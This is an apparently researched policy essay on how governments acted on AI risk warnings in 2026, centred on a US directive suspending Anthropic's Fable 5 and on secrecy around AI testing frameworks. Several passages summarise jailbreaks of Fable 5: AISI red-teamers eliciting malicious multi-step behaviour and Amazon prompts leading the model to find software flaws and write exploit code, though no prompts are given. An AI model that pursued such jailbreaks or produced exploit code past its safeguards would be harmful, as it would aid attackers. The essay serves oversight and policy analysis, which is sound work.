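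Britain had much longer to act on its warning. In October 2016, more than 950 people took part in Exercise Cygnus, which simulated the seventh week of a severe flu pandemic. The exercise report concluded that the country's plans and resources would not be enough, and raised particular doubts about whether care homes could cope. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry learned that by June 2020 the government had completed only eight of the exercise's 22 recommendations. Officials had put some of the work aside to prepare for leaving the European Union without a deal. In the first weeks of the pandemic, hospitals discharged about 25,000 patients to care homes, many of them untested for the virus.

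Both exercises were based on flu, so planners could not have learned everything they needed to know about a coronavirus from them. But the missing supplies and the weak care system remained problems even though officials knew about them.

After Cygnus, officials drafted a bill of emergency powers for a flu pandemic, which did save time when COVID-19 arrived. The government adapted the bill, and Parliament passed it as the Coronavirus Act in six days in March 2020.

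### The directive of 12 June 2026

Betts wrote mostly about leaders who dismiss correct warnings. The Trump administration did nearly the opposite in June 2026, when it acted within a day or so on a warning it may have misjudged.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to vetted partners on 9 June. Researchers at Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic, soon found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model past its safeguards, and told the company. According to Herrera and Nolan (2026) in *The week that changed AI*, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it on 11 June during a call with White House officials about something else. They suggested that he tell the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did so that day. The Next Web's *100 cybersecurity experts say banning Fable 5 hurts defenders more than hackers* reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and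 National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross were also told.

A government tester had already given a public warning. On 9 June Xander Davies, who leads AISI's red team, wrote on X that his staff had got malicious answers out of Fable 5 within a few hours. After two more days, they could sometimes make it carry out several malicious steps in a row. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), he called this "substantial progress" towards a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour. On this evidence AISI's finding looks more serious than Amazon's, but press reports say it was Amazon's that alarmed the Commerce Department.

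On Friday 12 June the administration gave Anthropic 90 minutes to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the models. Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 that afternoon. It barred every foreign national from both models, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The company could not check its users' nationality, so by ten o'clock it had cut off everyone.

According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Amazon's finding was modest. The prompts led Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. When Anthropic gave older models the same tasks, several found the same flaws, and all of them, including the much weaker Haiku 4.5, could write the same code. Anthropic obviously wanted to reach this conclusion, but Katie Moussouris, the head of a security company, also saw a copy of Amazon's findings and said the prompts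 were designed for defensive work.

The government's account was different. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), David Sacks said that a trusted partner of both sides had found the jailbreak, that the jailbreak could make a "cyber weapon" operable, and that Amodei had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Officials had also lost some trust in Anthropic. They had approved a list of 111 organisations to receive Mythos, then learned that the company had added about 50 more. They suspected one of these, a South Korean telecommunications firm, of ties to China. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the NSA was pressing for emergency export controls even before Fable 5 came out. Amazon's warning may therefore have given officials an opportunity to do something that some of them already wanted to do.

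The Commerce Department's export control chief later told Congress that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks, S&P Global reported. When asked whether his bureau had done the analysis, he pointed to CAISI. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested the original and improved safeguards and agreed they were extraordinarily strong. If this is right, the department either overrode its own testers or acted before they had finished.

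Nearly 150 security leaders signed a letter asking the administration to reverse the order. They argued that defenders need such models to find and repair flaws before adversaries do, and they wanted companies to get "appropriate time" to fix a problem, Defense One (2026) reported. Lawyers disagreed about whether the order was legal. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI thought it was on "very shaky legal ground". Rozenshtein found the legal basis plausible, but thought a ban on all foreign access could be justified only if Fable 5's safeguards were inadequate, which was the point in dispute. Harvard Law Review noted that one of the rules the department cited concerns military intelligence in a few countries, such as Russia and China, but the order covered foreigners from every country.

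The order was also a poor match for the danger. As written, it would have let an American criminal keep using Fable 5. It also took Mythos 5 away from vetted organisations that were using it for defence, even though the jailbreak bypassed Fable 5's safeguards.

The department relented in stages. Wingrove and Metz (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* that on 26 June it agreed to let "certain trusted partners" have Mythos 5 back. These partners were more than 100 American companies and agencies. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, 19 days after the suspension. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99 per cent of cases but also blocks more harmless coding requests. The company also promised officials earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas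 relevant to national security. Bove (2026) called the result an uneasy truce in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

One could defend the order as a precaution, since officials who hear that a model with hundreds of millions of users may help hackers cannot wait for certainty, and a suspension, unlike a large cyberattack, can be reversed. But Anthropic said on the evening of 12 June, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), that other public models could find the same flaws without any jailbreak. Testing this claim was the most useful check, and government testers could have done it over a weekend with little effort.

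The government also had early access. Anthropic says it worked with American officials, among others, to test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before the launch. The officials could have used that time to decide what kind of jailbreak would justify a recall, but there is no sign that they did. Even if they had received the model a month earlier, they might still have had no rule by 12 June.

### Why the encryption warning went better

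Officials handled the cryptographic disclosures of late 2026 more smoothly. The NSA employs mathematicians who can judge such a result, and the government could speed up its existing plan to replace the encryption.

This was an easier test in some ways because the NSA had to tell people to speed up something they were already doing, and no company had to withdraw a product.

### A recipient, a plan and people who can check

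The NSA was the obvious agency to tell about a weakness in encryption. No agency had a comparable role for jailbreaks, which is partly why Amazon's report went through the Treasury. In the agreement that ended the dispute, Anthropic agreed to notify "appropriate government counterparts" of serious jailbreaks, but that could mean the Commerce Department, the NSA, the National Cyber Director or all of them. Naming a single office, with a deputy to take over when its head resigns, would make it clear whom to notify.

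That office would then need a rule for what to do. In CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable*, Christopher Padilla, who ran export controls under George W. Bush, blamed the administration's trouble on "ad hoc, transactional policymaking." RUSI makes a related point about power, arguing that without a common standard, each company has to negotiate with the government alone.

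Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google have begun to draft one. Anthropic's proposal would score a jailbreak on four questions:

1. How far does it take an attacker beyond what existing tools already allow?
2. How many kinds of attack does it help with?
3. How little skill and effort does it take to turn it into a real attack?
4. How easily could someone else find it or look it up?

Amazon's jailbreak would score low on the first question if Anthropic's tests are right, and low on the second because it unlocked only one kind of task. AISI's jailbreak might have scored higher on the second. But companies wrote these questions, and the answers do not oblige a government to do anything. Officials would have to set the consequences themselves, such as giving the company two weeks to fix the problem after a low score and ordering immediate suspension after a high one.

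The government also needs someone who can answer the questions without relying on the company. To answer the first, a tester has to run the same prompts through a dozen older models and understand the code they produce, preferably before a minister or cabinet secretary has to decide. A government can name a recipient in a day and write a rule in a few weeks, but it has to recruit and train testers before the warning arrives.

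## Does a national security framing crowd out public transparency?

Officials who learn of a dangerous AI model early also help decide what everyone else may hear about it. The last premise of the national security argument is that the downsides of giving governments this knowledge are acceptable, and one possible downside is that the public ends up knowing less. Americans lost some public information about AI testing in 2026. It is harder to show that the security framing caused the loss, because Britain uses much the same framing and its testers still publish.

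### How an issue becomes a security issue

Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out the theory of securitisation in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). They treated security as something people do by speaking:

1. Someone with authority, such as a minister or a general, declares that a threat endangers the survival of something valued, usually the state.
2. He argues that ordinary politics is too slow or too open to deal with it.
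3. An audience, such as parliament or the voters, accepts this.
4. The authorities then take measures that the audience would not otherwise tolerate, such as keeping more secrets or bypassing the legislature.

A claim that the audience does not accept is only an attempt at securitisation. The theory does not provide a test of whether the threat is real. It holds that states should usually deal with problems through ordinary politics, but that some threats leave them no choice.

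RUSI applied the idea to AI in June 2026. It noted that people now routinely call models "capabilities", and that the British and American testing bodies have both moved from "safety" towards "security". RUSI accepts that frontier AI deserves some of this attention, but objects that a few people now decide who may use the models, and that outsiders cannot see the criteria or challenge a decision that goes against them. It also worries that focusing on the frontier will distract from basic protections, such as checking who is logging in.

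By the 1998 definition, the securitisation of American AI was incomplete. President Trump did not ask Congress to accept exceptional measures, and groups on both left and right objected to the secrecy. But Buzan and his colleagues also noted that securitisation can become routine. Armed forces and spy agencies keep secrets every day without having to argue for each one. Executive Order 14409 put the NSA's director in charge of choosing which models to preview, and this brought the agency's habits of secrecy into the process. The choice of agency may therefore affect public transparency more than anything officials say about the threat.

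Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia and a former White House lawyer, describes a further problem in *The Double Black Box* (2025). Outsiders cannot see what a security agency does, and the agency may not be able to explain why its AI system gave a particular answer. If the system wrongly identifies someone as a threat, the public never hears about the mistake, and the analyst who relied on it may not notice.

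Deeks writes about agencies that use AI, but secret testing has a similar weakness. Suppose NSA testers give a model too little computing time and wrongly conclude that it falls below the agency's threshold. They cannot learn from the model what they missed, and nobody outside can check their method. By contrast, when the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published its hacking results, it also published its limit on how much text a model could process, so readers could see that the results understated what the models could do.

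### What the public stopped learning

Executive Order 14409 made the hacking tests and the threshold secret from the start, but not the framework for how companies and agencies work together. Policymakers expected to see that framework, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The White House said it had finished the framework by the 1 August deadline but would not publish it. An official said that even if something was unclassified, "that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast" it.

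Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reported that Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies reviewed a draft of the framework in Washington on 4 August. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, argued that the secrecy favours large companies because most open-source developers had not seen the rules. This argument is a little weaker because smaller companies also reviewed the draft, and the White House had in any case left open-weight models out of the programme.

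In August, Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request federal records. The group asked only for unclassified records, according to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*. It sued four agencies on 1 September, and CBS News reported that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September. In *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, Allen (2026) explained the group's concern that the executive branch was choosing which companies could release their products and which customers could have them, without oversight from Congress or the public. This overstates what the order says, since the scheme is voluntary, but after the June directive against Anthropic a company might doubt that it could safely refuse.

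In September the two sides agreed on a shorter list of records. On 30 October the government refused to release any of them, a refusal that The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* says came despite that agreement. It had found 30 records, 60 pages in all, and gave the group a list describing each one. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises the list:

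| What the government withheld | Pages | Date | Grounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| The framework | 7 | 31 July | National security; a cybersecurity law; privileged internal advice |
| A draft executive order that includes discussion of legal authority | 7 | 24 May | Privileged internal advice |
| 28 messages telling AI companies which partners could have a model early | 46 | 25 June to 17 September | National security; a cybersecurity law; confidential business information |

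Even this list showed that officials were using the scheme and had begun approving partners five weeks before the date on the framework. The national security exemption applies only to classified information, so the government was apparently treating at least part of the framework as classified, although the order had not required this. The government gave no security reason for withholding the draft order, which it cited as its record of the scheme's legal authority. The framework had still not been published by early November, and no court was known to have ruled on the refusal.

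The public also lost reports from CAISI, the US centre that tests models. About a week after Trump signed the order, officials including the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, told the centre to stop publishing its assessments while they put the order into effect. That account comes from *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal article carried by Hindustan Times. The White House also told the centre to take down its May announcement of agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI.

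The pause was supposed to end when the framework was finished, but the reports did not resume then. Congress began asking why in August, and by November the centre was still not publishing its research, according to Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*. If the centre's staff report informally to the White House, they may leave no documents for Congress to request, and the Freedom of Information Act does not cover the president's closest advisers.

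From September 2025 through May 2026, the centre published at least three evaluations of particular models, or about one every three months. It is not known to have published any from June through October, though its partner, Scale AI, published the DualChem results. At its earlier average rate, the centre would have had about a 19 per cent chance of publishing none in those five months, so the count alone is weak evidence of a halt. The reported instruction is much stronger evidence.

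All three evaluations were of Chinese models. The centre had run more than 40 evaluations by then, so it was already keeping most of its work private. Its best-known public reports on testing American models before their release are from late 2024 and cover Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, which it tested with its British counterpart. The centre was already publishing little about unreleased American models, so the halt removed little public information about them. It mainly stopped reports on models that anyone can download, where secrecy has the least protective value.

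### Who still publishes

Deeks argued in "Secrecy Surrogates" (2020) that foreign allies, technology companies and American states can sometimes check secret government action when Congress and the courts cannot do so properly. All three still help the public learn about frontier AI.

Britain is the most useful ally here. AISI published its tests of Claude Mythos Preview within weeks of the model's announcement, and the head of its red team described his staff's success against Fable 5's safeguards on the day Anthropic released it. Both came more than a year after the institute put "security" in its name. But AISI can publish results only for models it can test. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models* attributes the request to keep new models from British testers to Cairncross's office. An American official called this the policy for "every new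 frontier model". The institute missed Mythos 5.1, but its director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that it had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release. If the companies follow the American policy consistently, AISI's results will arrive later or cover fewer models, for Americans as well as the British.

The companies also continue to publish system cards. Anthropic published one for Mythos Preview even though it never put the model on general sale. The public knows far more about that model from Anthropic than from the US government. But the company decides what to include. When METR studied AI's effect on Anthropic's research, even it could publish only its main estimate and little of the evidence it found most informative.

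California has made some of this disclosure compulsory. Its law SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies most fully to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. It combines public and confidential reporting:

- The company publishes a framework that explains how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk, including risk from models it uses internally.
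- When it releases a new frontier model, it publishes a report that summarises its risk assessments and says how far outside evaluators took part.
- It sends California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses.
- It reports serious incidents to the same office within 15 days, or within 24 hours to an appropriate authority if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

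The company may redact parts of the public documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must then describe what kind of information it removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. From 2027, the emergency office must report each year on the incidents without identifying the companies.

SB 53 gives the public much less information about unreleased models than it gives the state. A company does not have to publish a report on a model it never releases. The state's emergency office receives the summary of internal risks, but it has more experience with wildfires and earthquakes than with AI, and a summary does not let it test the model. Still, the law shows that a government can receive sensitive information about internal models while requiring companies to publish other information.

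### Did the security framing cause the loss?

The timing suggests that the national security framing did crowd out public transparency. The instruction to CAISI came within days of the order, from officials who wanted testing to give more weight to security. The Wall Street Journal reported that analysts thought security agencies were unlikely to share findings the way the civilian centre had. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal institute in New York, told the Associated Press that the administration was presenting model safety as a security matter that requires secrecy, at the expense of consumer protection, privacy and civil rights.

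The centre's long silence after the framework was complete does not show that security was the reason. Some officials saw the halt as a struggle over who would control testing. The centre also kept losing its directors, and a small office without a permanent head might publish less whatever its instructions.

The government had also withheld AI research for reasons unrelated to security. In October 2024, researchers at a conference in Virginia found 139 new ways to make AI systems misbehave, in an exercise run with NIST, the centre's parent agency. According to MPost's *NIST’s Unpublished AI Risk Study Remains Shelved Amid Administrative Change* (2025), NIST did not publish the resulting report because it might conflict with the new administration's policies.

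The centre also published reports for about a year after it first took on a stronger security role. When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it in June 2025, he complained of regulation "under the guise of national security", according to FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute*. But its new duties, listed in Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*, included leading unclassified evaluations of national security risks and looking for hidden weaknesses in foreign models. It published its first report on DeepSeek three months after the renaming.

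In June 2026, officials closer to the security agencies gained control over what the centre could publish. This fits the British evidence, since AISI has a security mission but belongs to a civilian department. A partial test is possible because Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, replaced Cairncross late in 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages*. If the centre starts publishing again under the same executive order, the halt probably had a lot to do with Cairncross and his rivalries. Continued silence would be harder to interpret, because the centre may still lack a director.

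### What needs to stay secret?

Some findings would help attackers more than anyone else. The clearest case is the undisclosed encryption weakness that the NSA warned of in December 2026, because replacing the affected method will take years. Test questions, such as DualChem's, also have to stay private to be useful.

Jason Ross Arnold, a political scientist who has written a book on the harms of government secrecy, supports more secrecy for advanced AI. In *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, Arnold (2025) proposed leaving low-risk models almost unregulated and requiring transparency for medium-risk models, except for sensitive details such as their weights. The state would treat the most dangerous models and the methods used to build them as secrets, and staff would need security clearances. He argues that transparency does nothing to stop Chinese spies from stealing from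 a laboratory.

That is a strong argument for hiding weights and training methods, but a weaker one for hiding what a model can do. A public description of a model's hacking skill does not let anyone copy the model. It might help a foreign intelligence service decide which laboratory to steal from, but a company that publicizes a model as widely as Anthropic publicized Mythos Preview has already given away that information.

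The government has also published the rules for a decision it makes in secret. When an agency finds an unknown software flaw, officials decide whether to tell the software's maker or keep the flaw secret and use it for spying. In November 2017 the White House published the rules for this decision. The rules name the agencies that take part and list what those agencies must consider, such as how widely people use the product and how likely someone else is to find the flaw. Publishing them gives attackers no information about any particular flaw.

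But published rules do not show whether officials follow them. The first published annual count, for the 2023 financial year, put the number of flaws the government had disclosed at 39 but did not include the number it had kept. Without that number, outsiders cannot tell whether officials usually favour defence.

The same division is possible for AI testing:

| Information | How publishing it could do harm | What could be public |
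|---|---|---|
| Details of an unrepaired flaw | Attackers could use it | The details, once most users have the fix |
| Test questions | Developers could train on the answers | The kinds of task and how testers score them |
| The threshold for government review | A developer could aim just below it | A general definition, without the exact score |
| Approved partners | It could expose a company's customers or attract hackers | The criteria, and the number of partners |
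| Legal authority, deadlines and who decides | Hard to see any | All of it |

Companies already publish thresholds of this general kind. OpenAI's definition of "critical" hacking ability, for example, describes what a model can do but reveals no test questions. The case for hiding every partner's name is also weaker than the government's refusal implies, because Anthropic named Apple, Google, Microsoft and others when it announced Project Glasswing. Some partners, such as a small water company, may have better reasons to stay anonymous.

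Keeping quiet can also do harm. The Wall Street Journal's report on Cairncross's departure describes a string of outages at banks, airlines, government agencies and technology companies, caused by fixes for flaws that AI had found. Democrats complained that the administration was slow to explain the outages. It would help a customer locked out of his bank account to know that a repair had gone wrong and that nobody had stolen his money, even if he wasn't told which flaw the bank was repairing. Without an explanation, rumours can spread, as they did in November when people wrongly concluded that a laboratory had broken RSA.

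### Designs that combine secrecy and publication

A testing agency could publish its reports after a fixed delay. The slower software fix in the earlier example took 145 days to reach half of users, so the agency might publish the technical details of an ordinary flaw after about five months. It could say much sooner that the model had found serious flaws and the software makers were fixing them. AISI already publishes some findings after a delay. In February 2026 it revised its estimate of how fast hacking ability was growing, and it published the new estimate in May.

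A fixed delay works only if publication is the default. An official who has to approve each report can postpone it indefinitely, as the halt at CAISI shows. A better rule would require publication on the due date unless a named official signs a written extension with a new date. Details of a weakness in encryption might need many extensions, but the public would at least know how many reports were overdue.

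Redacted reports can appear immediately. SB 53's requirement to explain each kind of redaction is a good model, but readers still have to trust whoever makes the redactions, so someone independent needs to read the full version.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes such readers for Executive Order 14409. It argues that nobody else can catch an error when the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. It would bring in federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. These outside organisations work mainly for the government and have cleared staff and secure buildings. Their contracts restrict work for others, so they would not depend on money from the companies whose models they assessed. Security agencies would still make the final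 decision. NIST would separately publish the criteria for becoming a trusted partner.

These centres would be better placed than most private evaluators. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), outside evaluators have little power over the AI companies they assess and may have conflicts of interest. In September, the companies promised the White House that they would work with an independent auditor or evaluator, but the Associated Press notes that they can limit an evaluator's access or stop using that evaluator. Evaluators also told NPR that test results may be a poor guide to how a model behaves in other settings, and making evaluators independent would not fix this.

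The proposal makes the centres independent of the companies, but much less so of the government. The Defense Department, which includes the NSA, would choose the centres and pays for much of their work. Their review could also use up several days of a 30-day preview. Above all, a second secret opinion would make the NSA's decision more reliable without telling the public anything. The centres could partly fix this by publishing each year how many models they had reviewed and how often they had disagreed with the NSA.

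They could also send the full findings to Congress. Its intelligence committees already handle secrets, and they can question officials, cut budgets and change the law. But members who learn something alarming usually cannot repeat it. After Sputnik was launched in 1957, the few who knew about the U-2 could not use that knowledge to calm the public. Few members or their staff could judge a technical report on a model without help, which is a reason to send them the assessors' disagreements as well as the agency's conclusions.

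Congress can ask for the existing framework without passing a new law. The Freedom of Information Act's exemptions do not authorize agencies to withhold information from Congress. The Justice Department has long interpreted "Congress" here as the chambers and committees, not individual members, but a federal appeals court rejected that narrow reading in 1979. From January 2027, committees under Democratic control will be able to subpoena the seven-page framework. The White House could still claim executive privilege, and a court might take years to settle the dispute.
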